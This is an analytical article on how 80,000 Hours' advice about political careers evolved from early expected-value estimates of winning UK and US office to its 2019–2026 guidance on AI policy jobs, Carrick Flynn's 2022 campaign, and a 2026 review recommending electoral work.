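# 80,000 Hours' advice on running for office and working in politics to reduce AI risk

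## Early estimates of what a politician could achieve, 2012 to 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in London that researches which careers do the most good and gives free career advice. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in October 2011, and its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to help others as much as possible. Much of its advice takes the form of career reviews, which each assess the pros and cons of one path, describe who is likely to suit it and give a recommendation.

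Three ideas recur in these reviews. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of directing £1 billion has the same expected value as directing £10 million for certain. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a career compared with others who enter it. Career capital is the skills, contacts and credentials that lead to better opportunities later. Career capital matters a good deal in politics because most people who aim for high office never reach it and have to do something else.

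Between 2012 and 2015, writers at 80,000 Hours asked how likely a talented graduate was to win national office, and how much public money that person could then steer towards whatever cause they favoured. This early work on politics had nothing to do with AI, although by 2025 the organisation listed power-seeking AI systems first among the problems it wanted people to work on.

### The odds for an Oxford student politician

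The researcher Carl Shulman made the first estimates in 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*. The House of Commons had 650 members in a country of about 62 million, so a random Briton had a 1 in 96,000 chance of being a current MP. Including former and future MPs raised the total to at least 3,100 living people, and the chance of ever serving to 1 in 20,000. Shulman put that chance at roughly 1 in 500 for Oxford graduates and 1 in 125 for graduates of Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), which attracts would-be politicians. Leaving out foreign students raised the PPE estimate to 1 in 108.

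Most PPE graduates never run for anything, so Shulman looked for a group that had shown some interest in elections. He looked up the later careers of 22 past presidents of Oxford's student union and of the Oxford Union, a debating society, starting with those of 1974. Ten had gone into politics in some form, and four of them had become MPs. He could not trace about four of the others, and assumed that half of those had tried for office and failed. That makes about four successes among twelve people who tried, in line with his estimate of "perhaps 1 in 3" for reaching office. He suggested that the chance of becoming prime minister was between 1 in 300 and 1 in 500.

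Four in twelve is a very small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The classification is also loose, because one of the ten rose through the local civil service to run a London council and may never have wanted a seat in Parliament. The figure describes people who had already won a hotly contested election among ambitious students. Shulman expected lower odds for a student who was equally interested in politics but had less proven skill at it.

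Shulman also left open how much good someone could do in high office, though a small chance of reaching it is worth pursuing only if they could do a lot. He wrote that anyone making the case for politics would have to explain how to use the influence and how much of it a neglected cause could absorb.

### Putting a sum of money on a political career

Paul Christiano, who later became known for research on AI alignment, wrote *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* (2014) for a case study of an Oxford PPE student who had asked about British politics. He multiplied a series of fractions to estimate a politician's influence on public spending, which he chose because it is easier to measure than laws or speeches.

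| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford PPE graduates' share of the influence held by MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Counts of MPs and cabinet members, with a judgement on how to weight them |
| One capable, committed graduate's share of that | 1/50 | Class size, and impressions from talking to students |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Policy's share of influence on spending | 1/2 | Judgement |
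| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Budget figure |
| **Money influenced** | **£150 million** | |
| Discount for unusual aims | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for slow and indirect influence | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |
| **Money directed to one's own causes** | **£7.5–75 million** | |

The first two rows multiply to 1/300. PPE graduates from Oxford made up about 5% of MPs, but 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. Christiano weighted the two figures roughly equally and got 15%, which he rounded to 1/6. About 200 British students took the course each year. After talking to some of them, he judged that between a fifth and a third were set on a political career. A committed student was therefore one of 40 to 70 competitors, and he used 1/50 for the estimate.

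The next two rows multiply to 1/16. Christiano gave half of all influence to voters, who choose the politicians and limit what they can get away with. He gave half of the rest to civil servants, regulators and international bodies. That left a quarter for party politics, and he gave half of it to party figures outside Parliament, financial interests and the like, leaving MPs and ministers with an eighth. He then halved that eighth because the officials who carry out a policy have a lot of freedom in how they spend the money.

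The estimate uses one year's budget, even though an MP can serve for decades, because each year also brings a new graduating class. Over thirty years, for example, thirty classes share thirty budgets, so each class's share equals one year's spending. The £150 million is the total for a whole career, averaged over all committed graduates, including those who reach the cabinet and those who never win a seat.

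The fractions assume that influence can be divided into shares that add up to a whole. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning about influence in politics* (2014), a set of preliminary notes from the month before, defends this assumption. It argues that if 100 politicians have one vote each, each has about 1% of their combined influence, however complicated the process. If respect for precedent lets each government change the law only slightly, each can do little, but whatever it does will bind its successors in the same way, and the two effects roughly cancel. Party discipline works similarly. An MP who can hardly defy the party line has less freedom, but gains more by shifting the line, since everyone else has to follow it too. The effects no longer cancel when the pressure comes from outside the group. Influence then passes to whoever is applying the pressure, which is why Christiano had to subtract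 shares for voters and officials.

80,000 Hours argued that the influence of a politician's vote averages out, although a single vote often changes nothing and occasionally decides the outcome, because a person choosing a career cannot know in advance which votes will be decisive. It expected the first few politicians with a given aim to do better than average, because they can pick the best openings.

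This is a reasonable way to think about a large group of politicians over a long period, but it is less reliable for an individual. *Becoming a Member of Parliament*, a later guide from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that much of the expected value of being an MP comes from the chance of becoming a minister, secretary of state or prime minister. Christiano allowed for this by giving the cabinet half the weight. But because so much of the value depends on senior posts, most committed graduates would move far less than £150 million, many would move nothing, and a few would move billions. Anyone who uses the average to forecast their own career is assuming that their chance of a senior post is typical for the group.

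### Why unusual goals cost more

An MP with a notional £150 million of influence cannot use it the way a philanthropist uses money. Christiano tries to account for this difference with a final discount of between 1/2 and 1/20, depending on the politician's aims.

Christiano halved the value twice for a politician with unusual aims, for two reasons, which gives the 1/4 in the table. First, getting anything through requires support, or at least tolerance, from a party, officials and other politicians. Someone whose aims are as widely shared as anyone else's can coordinate as easily as their rivals, but someone with a rare aim has to bargain for support. Bargaining is less efficient than working with people who want the same thing, and there may even be norms against doing it openly. Second, future governments have no reason to continue a project they never cared about. Christiano also remarked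 that a person who cares about effectiveness probably does have unusual aims.

The other part concerns how precisely a politician can direct their influence. Much of it works through precedent, norms and the terms of public debate, often years later. That may be enough for a politician with a broad aim, such as a larger welfare state or more use of numbers in policy, and Christiano counted half of such a politician's influence. It is of little use to a politician who wants funding for one particular organisation. Christiano guessed that half to two thirds of the total comes after the politician leaves office, and that perhaps half works through social effects too general to serve a specific project. Excluding both leaves about a fifth.

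So the £75 million figure applies to people with broad and popular goals, and the £7.5 million figure to people with narrow and unusual ones. The lower figure is usually more relevant to readers of 80,000 Hours, who come to it looking for neglected problems. The range reflects this difference in goals, and Christiano put the margin of error at an order of magnitude or more on top of it.

Several of the numbers have weaker support than the presentation suggests. In his summary, Christiano described the 1/8 and the 1/2 as informed by a survey of the political science literature. In the body of the article, he wrote that brief searches had found no credible work that helped much in estimating the 1/8, and that he had drawn on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. For the 1/2 he relied on intuition and similar evidence. He called his choices conservative throughout, yet he expected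 the estimate to fall with further inquiry, whereas a conservative estimate ought to be as likely to rise.

The estimate also depends heavily on who the graduate is. Christiano repeated the calculation for a random student from Oxford or Cambridge, dividing a third of political influence among 8,000 students a year. That came to about £1.9 million, or £94,000 to £940,000 after the discount. Most of these students never seek office, and he guessed that intending to do so would raise the figure at least tenfold, to something like £1–10 million. He thought the value would be close to zero for many other people.

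Despite these weaknesses, the estimate let 80,000 Hours compare politics with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Christiano concluded that for a student like the one in the case study, politics could compete with finance even counting only the money a politician could redirect, and might be clearly better once law-making and a public platform were included. He also corrected for the good that the redirected money would have done in its original use. If the new use is three times as valuable as the old one, two thirds of the apparent benefit remains.

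### The 2014 recommendation

The same month, 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the most difference?* ranked party politics in the UK third of 16 careers, behind technology entrepreneurship and consulting. Party politics scored the maximum of 5 for direct contribution and for advocacy, 3 for career capital and 2 for donations. Career capital counted three times as much as each of the other factors. With those weights, party politics totals 21 points and founding effective nonprofits, which ranked fourth, totals 22, so the order cannot have come from the scores alone. 80,000 Hours described the ratings as informed judgement calls and expected them to change.

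In August 2014, 80,000 Hours followed up with a career review called *Party politics*, a term it used for joining a party with the aim of winning office. It rated this path "Recommended" and said that, for someone well suited to it, this might be the best way to have a social impact. But it labelled the review "exploratory", and relied on Christiano's estimate for its claim that the path was highly influential in expectation. The review was mainly about the UK. 80,000 Hours had not researched the American system, and had only the impression that Americans more often build a career elsewhere, frequently in law, before running for office.

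The review also argues, independently of the arithmetic, that self-interest gives talented people too little reason to enter politics, because most who do end up with little power or recognition. Someone who cares about the expected benefit to others can accept those odds, and so may face less competition from able people than the field's importance would suggest.

80,000 Hours gave as much space to the cautions as to the case in favour. The early years of a political career might build skills and contacts of little use outside politics and policy, so a person who failed, as most would, could end up with fewer options than before. 80,000 Hours noted the common belief that seeking power corrupts people, and expected politicians to find it hard to keep their values under constant pressure to follow the party line and compromise. They would also work long hours and face an intrusive press. It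 advised people against the path unless they would find the work interesting whatever the outcome, and suggested a low-commitment test first, such as student politics or an internship in an MP's office.

### The odds of reaching Congress

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours began to fill the gap in estimates for the United States with *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?*, which acknowledges help from Shulman and Todd. It used reference class forecasting, which means finding a group you belong to and seeing what share of it succeeded.

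The first group was former congressional staffers, whose work 80,000 Hours later reviewed as a career in *Congressional staffing*. Congress employed about 15,000 politically oriented staff at a time. Assuming each stayed five years, there were some 100,000 present and former staffers between the ages of 40 and 75. Of these, 102 were sitting members of Congress, or about 1 in 1,000. Members stay for 12 years on average, so the seats turn over about three times in those 35 years, which raises a staffer's chance of serving at some point to 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours guessed that 1 in 8 staffers wanted to run. Assuming that the others never win a seat, those who want one have about a 1 in 40 chance.

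The same method gave Harvard Law School graduates a 1 in 375 chance of serving in Congress at some point, based on 18 alumni in Congress and about 20,000 graduates of the right age. Contacts at the school thought that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 students would seriously consider running, so the odds for those students would be between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12. Figures for the law schools of Yale, Georgetown and the University of Texas were within a factor of two of Harvard's.

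These odds depend mostly on the share of aspirants, which nobody had measured. If 1 in 4 staffers hoped for a seat, the odds for each of them would be 1 in 80. If 1 in 10 Harvard students would consider running, the odds for each of those students would be nearer 1 in 40. The assumption that only aspirants win also raises the estimated odds. A lawyer who first thinks of Congress at 45 would have answered no as a student, yet the method counts that lawyer's seat as won by a classmate who answered yes. Christiano's 1/50 has the same weakness, since it assumes that PPE graduates who went into politics without having planned to have no influence.

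A high success rate also does not show that the job or the degree caused the success. Staffers gain experience and contacts in Washington, but before they arrived they were already obsessed with politics and good enough to win a competitive post. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it could not separate the two effects. Political scientists face the same problem. *Experience, institutions, and candidate emergence*, a study of how service in a state legislature affects later political careers, cites research linking the decision to run to ambition, gender, personality, wealth and party preferences. Any of these could differ between Harvard Law graduates and everyone else. The figures therefore offer a rough starting point for someone who already resembles a successful candidate, but little evidence of how much law school would help someone who does not.

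A group's average chance may not apply to most of its members. 80,000 Hours suspected that a few law graduates had a very high chance and most had almost none. It looked for charisma, strong self-belief, political contacts and views in the mainstream of the home district. It advised that a motivated person who could become a staffer or get into a top law school, and who seemed a fairly good fit for politics, probably had a better than 1 in 100 chance, and that the most politically skilled perhaps had a better than 1 in 10 chance.

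The author then considered whether a 1 in 100 chance was enough. The federal budget was about $4 trillion a year, or $7.5 billion for each of the 535 members of Congress. If members' opinions could redirect only 10% of that, each member would move $750 million a year, and a 1 in 100 chance of doing so would be worth $7.5 million a year. The author thought regulation, foreign policy and the other powers of Congress might double the value.

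The $7.5 million is for each year in office, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's £7.5 million, which covers a career and already includes his heaviest discount. Over an average tenure of 12 years, the American figure would be $90 million. Christiano's discounts would reduce that to between $4.5 million and $45 million, which is at least the same order of magnitude as his own result. The agreement is weak support for either estimate, because both guess how much of the budget politicians control (a tenth in one, a sixteenth in the other) and assign each politician an average share. A new member of the minority party would influence much less than a 535th of $400 billion.

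A member also cannot use that influence for only one cause. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that legislators from the movement would have to vote on every bill and would inherit their party's opponents, most of whom would not object to the legislators' particular priorities.

The early estimates also all measure what an office-holder controls, but the good a person does by winning depends on what the alternative winner would have done with the seat. In February 2014, 80,000 Hours named this as its main uncertainty about party politics, saying it did not know how much better a newcomer could be than the people who already go into politics. It was more confident in its 2026 review, *US electoral politics*, where it told readers that they had a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace.

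## Advice on politics and AI policy, 2019 to 2025

After its 2015 estimate of the odds of reaching Congress, 80,000 Hours wrote very little about elected office for ten years. In September 2025, its archive on party politics had twelve items: four blog posts from 2014 and 2015, and eight podcast episodes from December 2021 onwards. Its written advice on AI and government in these years mostly covered jobs filled by hiring or appointment.

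### Specialists rather than politicians

Much of that advice goes back to *Working in US AI policy*, which 80,000 Hours published in January 2019 and revised in July 2023. Niel Bowerman, hired as 80,000 Hours' specialist on these careers, wrote it after talking with senior officials, federal employees, congressional staffers and researchers at AI companies.

The article is based on the fear that companies or countries could neglect safety in a race to get ahead. The US government could make such a race worse or prevent it, so 80,000 Hours wanted more people in government who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. It guessed that at least 20 senior offices would be involved in the decisions. If about 10% of entrants reach a senior role, filling those 20 posts takes about 200 people.

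To show that one official can matter, 80,000 Hours divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at different levels.

| Group | Number of people | Budget per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million |
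| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million |

The Senior Executive Service is the top tier of the civil service, just below presidential appointees. The results match the 2022 budget of $1.7 trillion, although the text still gives the older figure of $1.2 trillion. 80,000 Hours called the method an upper bound on average influence because it counts the same dollar three times, for the appointee, the senior civil servant and the junior one.

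Under a simple model of promotion, a federal employee in Washington would spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. Multiplying that by $142 million gives about $8.5 million a year, close to the $7.5 million a year that 80,000 Hours had calculated in 2015 for someone with a 1 in 100 chance of a seat in Congress. But the 2015 calculation was based on only a tenth of the budget being movable, while the 2019 one was based on all discretionary spending being movable and counted it several times over, so comparing the two results doesn't show which career is better.

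In a note to the article, 80,000 Hours reused its 2015 estimates of law graduates' and congressional staffers' chances of being elected, citing them as a sign that people with the right background can reach influential positions of any kind. This inference is loose, because voters and promotion boards look for different things, and 80,000 Hours had no data on how often elite graduates rise in the civil service, only the common belief in Washington that they do.

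80,000 Hours preferred specialists to politicians because elected officials have to be generalists. They rely on experts inside government to carry out their wishes and to advise them on priorities and strategy. Most of the mid-level and senior government employees interviewed could describe a large effect they had had, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. More often, they said, they had stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours couldn't check these stories, and people tend to overrate their own importance. Even if all the stories are true, they show that experts matter a lot, but not that they matter more than the politicians who choose which experts to listen to.

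80,000 Hours named government roles that did not involve standing for election: political appointments, the Senior Executive Service and the staff of congressional committees. It named think tanks and AI companies as other places to work. To get into these roles, it suggested fellowships, a law degree or a master's, or an internship in Congress. It advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where promotion is slow. Several people with government experience recommended finding an official who was rising quickly, winning their trust and becoming indispensable to them.

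### The arguments against a policy career

80,000 Hours thought the typical person on this path would have little social impact. To have a large impact, someone would have to be in the right part of government at the right time and recognise the right action. AI would also have to carry large risks or benefits, and coordination between countries and companies would have to be possible, but not so easy that it would happen anyway. There would also have to be moments when a decision fixes the course of events for a long time. 80,000 Hours put no probabilities on these conditions, but if there are five and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is about 3%.

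So 80,000 Hours was willing to recommend a path on which most people fail, as it had with party politics in 2014. The low chance of winning can't be the only reason its list of roles left out running for office.

International coordination had a mixed record. Governments had cut ozone-destroying gases under the Montreal Protocol, but three decades of climate talks had not stopped carbon emissions from rising. Coordinating on AI might be easier if only a few countries or companies can build the most advanced systems, and harder if the leader gains a large advantage.

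80,000 Hours thought a policy job at a leading AI company was better than an equally senior one in Washington. The companies were closer to the technology, had fewer senior people sharing influence, and offered an easy route into government later. It also warned that serving as an appointee in one administration can rule a person out of serving under the other party, and told readers to think about their political allegiances before declaring them.

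An early version of 80,000 Hours' broader review of AI governance careers, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, from 2021, included party politics among its examples of top jobs, but mainly as a route to advising. Readers could aim for an influential position advising on emerging technology, perhaps after starting as a staffer in Congress. The review also listed joining a campaign among the entry-level jobs that give experience and contacts.

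### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Carrick Flynn had commented on the US AI policy article. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. In 2022 he ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth congressional district.

Donors connected with effective altruism made Flynn's campaign one of the best-funded primary campaigns in American history. Much of the support came through Protect Our Future, a political action committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. House Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats to the House, also backed him. In May he lost to Andrea Salinas, receiving about half as many votes as she did.

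Flynn's supporters had mostly cited pandemic prevention as the reason to support him. The Biden administration had a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, but Congress had funded almost none of it, and no member had made it a core issue. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some supporters argued that even a chance below 1% of getting the plan through Congress was very valuable, because a pandemic can kill millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

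The critic on the same forum who noted that legislators must vote on every bill answered that one new member could do very little. Flynn would have arrived in January, after most of the year's budget negotiations. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of winning the House, which they won that November, and the Senate minority could block a bill in any case. Of 101 new representatives in a recent Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed.

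The last figure probably understates what a new member can do, because it counts only a bill's main sponsor and misses any clause that a new member gets into someone else's bill. 80,000 Hours later pointed out in its guide to Washington institutions that few bills pass on their own, and that most policy changes are made through large bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

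A small influence also doesn't defeat the expected value argument by itself. Suppose the plan was worth $1 trillion and Flynn would have raised its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. His election would then have been worth $1 billion on that issue alone. The critic had good reasons to think his influence would be small, but to refute the argument this way they would have had to show that it was even smaller, or that the campaign had downsides.

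### Would effective altruists become a faction of one party?

The critic did think there were such drawbacks. Almost all effective altruists lived in districts where only a Democrat could win, and only about 3% identified as right-wing. If the movement ran many candidates, the winners would in practice form a faction of the Democratic Party.

That would make it harder to recruit Republicans, who were about half the population and already scarce in the movement. It would also give opponents in each race a reason to attack effective altruism publicly, and make Republican legislators less willing to cooperate on the obscure but useful bills that Congress often passes with bipartisan support. By the critic's count, Democrats had held the White House and both chambers for only four years since 2000, so the movement could seldom rely on one party.

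The critic preferred an alternative from the economist Robin Hanson, who compared politics to a tug-of-war. Most of the effort goes into a few familiar disputes, and a single left-right dimension explains about 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Someone who pulls the rope sideways, by working on a question neither side cares about, meets little resistance. Effective altruists had money and skill at persuasion but no organised opponents, and running candidates would create some.

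Another forum member replied that the case for seeking office might be much stronger in other countries. That seems right, at least in countries with proportional systems, because a small party there can win a few seats and bargain with several possible partners, while an American candidate nearly always has to join one of the two major parties.

The critic was arguing against a movement that recruits and funds many candidates, and explicitly said the argument did not apply to people who decide for themselves to run. The critic also had no objection to working on campaigns, and was surprised that nobody in the discussion had suggested joining congressional staffs.

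The argument also depended on politicians and the public not caring much about existential risks. That was a fair description of attitudes to AI in 2022. In the survey the critic cited, at most 1% of Americans named advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The critic also found no case of a voter or journalist asking Flynn about any of the movement's priorities. But a year later, President Biden was calling for new laws on AI, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had launched a framework for writing them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a review from 2026, cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

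Once an issue draws that much attention, it will have opponents even if its supporters stay out of elections. But a movement that supplies candidates to only one party could still speed up the partisan split, and 80,000 Hours was still warning in 2026 that associating AI safety with an ideological camp makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. The case against recruiting candidates for only one party is therefore stronger than the case against any particular person running, especially a Republican.

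### The podcast and the 2023 review

Politics came up more often on 80,000 Hours' podcast than in its written advice. In December 2021 the podcast released an interview about the long-term future with Andrew Yang, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. An interview with Bankman-Fried about taking a high-risk approach to doing good followed in April 2022, a month before the Oregon primary. In July 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein discussed what Washington could do about existential risk from AI, and that October Tantum Collins talked about his AI policy work at the White House and Google DeepMind. In August 2024 Nathan Calvin discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.

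Of these five guests, only Yang had run for office. The others had tried to influence policy as a donor, a journalist, an official and an advocate, which is roughly the mix of careers 80,000 Hours was recommending in writing.

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new review of AI governance careers. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a condensed version of the review from the same year, divides the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI companies, and international coordination. Elected office isn't one of them, and the section on government work is about officials and staff.

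Campaigns and candidacy appear much further down, in a list of other ways to gain career capital. 80,000 Hours wrote that campaign work and party politics could teach people about policy, help good lawmakers and shape the debate about AI. It added that this work might polarise opinion, and that joining a party could limit a person's impact whenever that party was out of power. Readers "could even try to become an elected official", though it noted that this was competitive. It advised those who did to find well-informed advisers they could trust, because a politician has too many other duties to concentrate on AI.

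This was a change from 2021, when 80,000 Hours listed party politics among the top jobs but mostly meant advising. The 2023 version discussed running for office openly but ranked it lower. 80,000 Hours didn't attribute its cautions to Flynn's defeat or to the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. It had given a similar warning about party allegiance to people seeking political appointments, and the risk of being out of power applies to them and to congressional staff as much as to politicians.

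80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* records an update to the full review in August 2024.

### Where to work in 2025

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours moved from advising on whether to work in US policy to advising on where to work. *The US AI policy landscape*, which the organisation has since updated, covers the five institutions it guessed were the most impactful for AI. It numbered them but did not present the order as a ranking.

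The White House comes first because its staff of only about 2,000 helps direct an executive branch of some three million people, and a president can act within hours in a crisis. Federal departments and agencies come second. They turn laws into rules and decide how to enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, controls exports of advanced chips. Congress is third because it sets the budget and most large, lasting changes need its consent. But 80,000 Hours noted that members usually put re-election first, that bills stall for years, and that power has been moving to the executive branch for decades.

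State governments have less reach but often act faster. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and New York enacted similar rules the following January. But Congress can override state laws, and in June 2025 it considered banning some state AI laws for ten years. The fifth group is think tanks and advocacy organisations, which have no formal power but supply ideas, and often staff, to people who have it. Their influence is sporadic, and 80,000 Hours thought that early in a career the experience of working at one was usually worth more than any direct effect on policy.

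80,000 Hours advised people looking for a first job to avoid "tunnel vision on AI policy roles". An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but also meets people and learns how decisions get made, which can help more than an AI job that offers neither. 80,000 Hours told readers to judge a first job by the contacts, knowledge, skills and credentials the job would give them. It also advised them to keep their options open, since even a donation to a candidate can tie someone to one party.

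This is slightly at odds with another part of the same advice. Chances to change policy can open suddenly and close again. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To use such a chance, people must already have expertise and connections, and someone who has spent years on other subjects may have the connections but not the expertise. In its 2023 revision of the older article, 80,000 Hours had said that growing interest in AI might make it better to gain experience directly related to AI.

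80,000 Hours advised people to choose between general preparation and an early move into AI based on how soon they expected the important decisions to come. It said those who expected them within three to five years should move earlier, through a short master's degree, a fellowship or a job on a congressional staff, which often requires only a bachelor's degree. But it thought some general preparation was often worthwhile unless a person was confident that AI able to match humans at most work was fairly likely by 2027. It also thought people more often overestimated than underestimated how long they would need to become useful.

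Running for office is hard to fit into either schedule. Someone who builds a local reputation first may reach office too late, while running at once may end in a loss and leave the candidate identified with a party when seeking later jobs. 80,000 Hours didn't work through this problem in 2025. It mentioned running for office only in a note, alongside journalism and work at international organisations, as possibly the best choice for people with unusual skills.

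## The March 2026 recommendation to run for office or work on campaigns

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours published *US electoral politics*, a career review that recommends running for office. Four months earlier, 80,000 Hours had mentioned this option only in a note. It rated the path "Recommended", as it had rated party politics in 2014, this time after a "medium-depth investigation". It didn't explain why it had returned to the subject.

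The review covers two careers, running for office and helping candidates win. People can do the second on a campaign's staff or at an outside organisation such as a party committee or a super PAC. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. In 2014 and 2015, 80,000 Hours had estimated the odds of winning and how much money an office-holder could influence. In this review it gave neither estimate and based its case on claims about how American elections work.

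### Why small efforts might have large effects

The argument starts from the power of the US government, which spends more than $7 trillion a year. 80,000 Hours considers the United States the most influential actor on most of the problems it cares about, including AI. Small margins decide who controls that government. By 80,000 Hours' count, control of Congress had changed twice since 2016 and the presidency had alternated in each of the last three elections, and a swing of a few points in a few states could have reversed any of these results. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats then won control of Congress in November 2026. A few districts often decide which party holds the majority, so someone who can influence one of them has a small chance of influencing everything the majority does.

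A majority in Congress matters because it sets the agenda. 80,000 Hours credits Democratic control with the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and Republican control with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes. It also cites 2016, when a Republican Senate refused to hold hearings for a Democratic president's Supreme Court nominee, Merrick Garland, and left the seat for the next president to fill. The CHIPS Act is a poor example, since 17 Republican senators and 24 Republican representatives voted for it, but in the other two cases the opposite majority would almost certainly have acted differently.

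In a safe seat, which one party almost always wins, voters choose between people more than between parties, usually in the primary. Primaries in effect settle most of New York's seats in Congress, according to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026). Two candidates from the same party can differ a lot in how seriously they take AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote SB 1047, and argues that another Democrat in his seat would probably have had other priorities or might even have opposed such a bill. Its Republican example is Jay Obernolte, who represents a safe district in California and has led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. He has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, and few other Republicans could have brought the same technical understanding to the role.

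Wiener is the stronger example because his persistence changed the law. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed his SB 1047, but Wiener then wrote a narrower AI safety bill that became law in September 2025. Obernolte's career shows that expertise can earn a legislator a position as chair, but 80,000 Hours doesn't say what he did as chair that someone else wouldn't have done.

80,000 Hours thinks the party matters more in a competitive seat. On the most widely used measure of congressional voting, the most moderate Democrat is still to the left of the most moderate Republican, so even a narrow win replaces one voting record with a very different one. But the measure covers votes on every subject, few of which concern AI, so it can't show that the parties differ on AI. Newsom's veto of a fellow Democrat's bill suggests that differences within a party can be just as important.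 For someone who cares mainly about AI, the case for working in competitive races is therefore weaker than the case for safe ones, at least until the parties settle on opposing positions on AI.

State offices matter to the argument partly because most state legislatures draw the districts for the US House, and a few maps can decide which party has the majority. In *It's really hard to run for political office*, Samuels describes running for Congress in St Louis in a district that either party could win, until the Republican legislature redrew it late in the 2022 session and moved it about 10 points against him. Many national politicians also start in state legislatures. 80,000 Hours says that the choice of an Illinois state senator can affect who wins the presidency 12 years later, as it did with Barack Obama. Large states can also regulate AI themselves, and companies that have to follow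 California's rules may find it simplest to follow them everywhere.

Finally, 80,000 Hours argues that politics suits people who expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Elections happen on fixed dates, new campaign workers can be useful within months, and the results come within a year or two. 80,000 Hours also guesses that laws and institutions will keep people at least partly in charge of political decisions for the foreseeable future, and that candidates will still want human advisers even when AI can do many campaign tasks.

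The point about speed applies more to campaign staff than to candidates. In many states, the deadline for entering the 2026 congressional primaries had passed or was weeks away when the review came out. Most readers who decided to run for Congress would have had to wait for the 2028 election and would take office as junior legislators in January 2029. 80,000 Hours itself says that building influence in a legislature takes years.

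### What the work costs

Most campaigns lose. 80,000 Hours warns that a candidate may work full time for months or years, often without pay, and that even a small race can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2024 federal regulators made it easier for candidates to pay themselves from campaign funds, but some states ban this in lower-level races, and many candidates avoid it to save money or reassure donors. State legislators earn less than $45,000 a year on average, although some states treat the job as part-time.

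New legislators also have little power. Committee seats, floor time and access to leaders depend on seniority, loyalty and how vulnerable a member is at the next election. A member's influence also depends on who else wins, and a recession or a war can push AI off the agenda. Members of the House face voters every two years and can spend hours a day raising money. Colleagues, party leaders and donors may press them to compromise on the issues they ran on in return for later support.

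80,000 Hours also warns that winning could do harm, but doesn't describe how. For example, a new member could push a badly drafted AI bill that makes colleagues reluctant to support a better one.

Campaign jobs are short and poorly paid, and often require moving to another state. Staff may also struggle to find a candidate who will spend political capital on AI after the election. 80,000 Hours also warns of value drift. People who spend years in a political coalition tend to adopt its priorities, and may keep working for the party's success when they could do more good by cooperating with the other side or leaving politics. Campaign work also permanently associates someone with a party. This limits later jobs with the other party, as 80,000 Hours had already warned would-be political appointees, and can count against them at some think tanks. Readers who may want a policy job should therefore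 ask someone in that field before doing campaign work.

### Who might suit the work, and what charity law rules out

No particular degree or job history is essential. For campaign work, 80,000 Hours looks for adaptability, hustle and good communication. It says experience in shops or customer service helps because it involves dealing with the public. Analysts who can read polls honestly are useful because many people in politics want to hear that their side is winning. But 80,000 Hours puts most weight on thinking strategically about winning, which it says many politically engaged people find hard. When asked what a campaign should say, they suggest what they find compelling themselves rather than what would persuade an undecided voter.

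Candidates need to like talking to people all day and be comfortable with public scrutiny. They also need a high tolerance for risk, since they typically get only a few chances to run before others stop seeing them as viable. Many elected offices require US citizenship, but campaign jobs don't.

80,000 Hours also suggests that people who are wary of politics and not very ideological may be a better fit, provided they would enjoy the work. It thinks they are less prone to partisanship, motivated reasoning and value drift. This is plausible, but 80,000 Hours offers no evidence for it, and wary people may also be quicker to quit or less willing to ask strangers for money and votes. Wariness probably helps most when a campaign worker is deciding which candidate to support.

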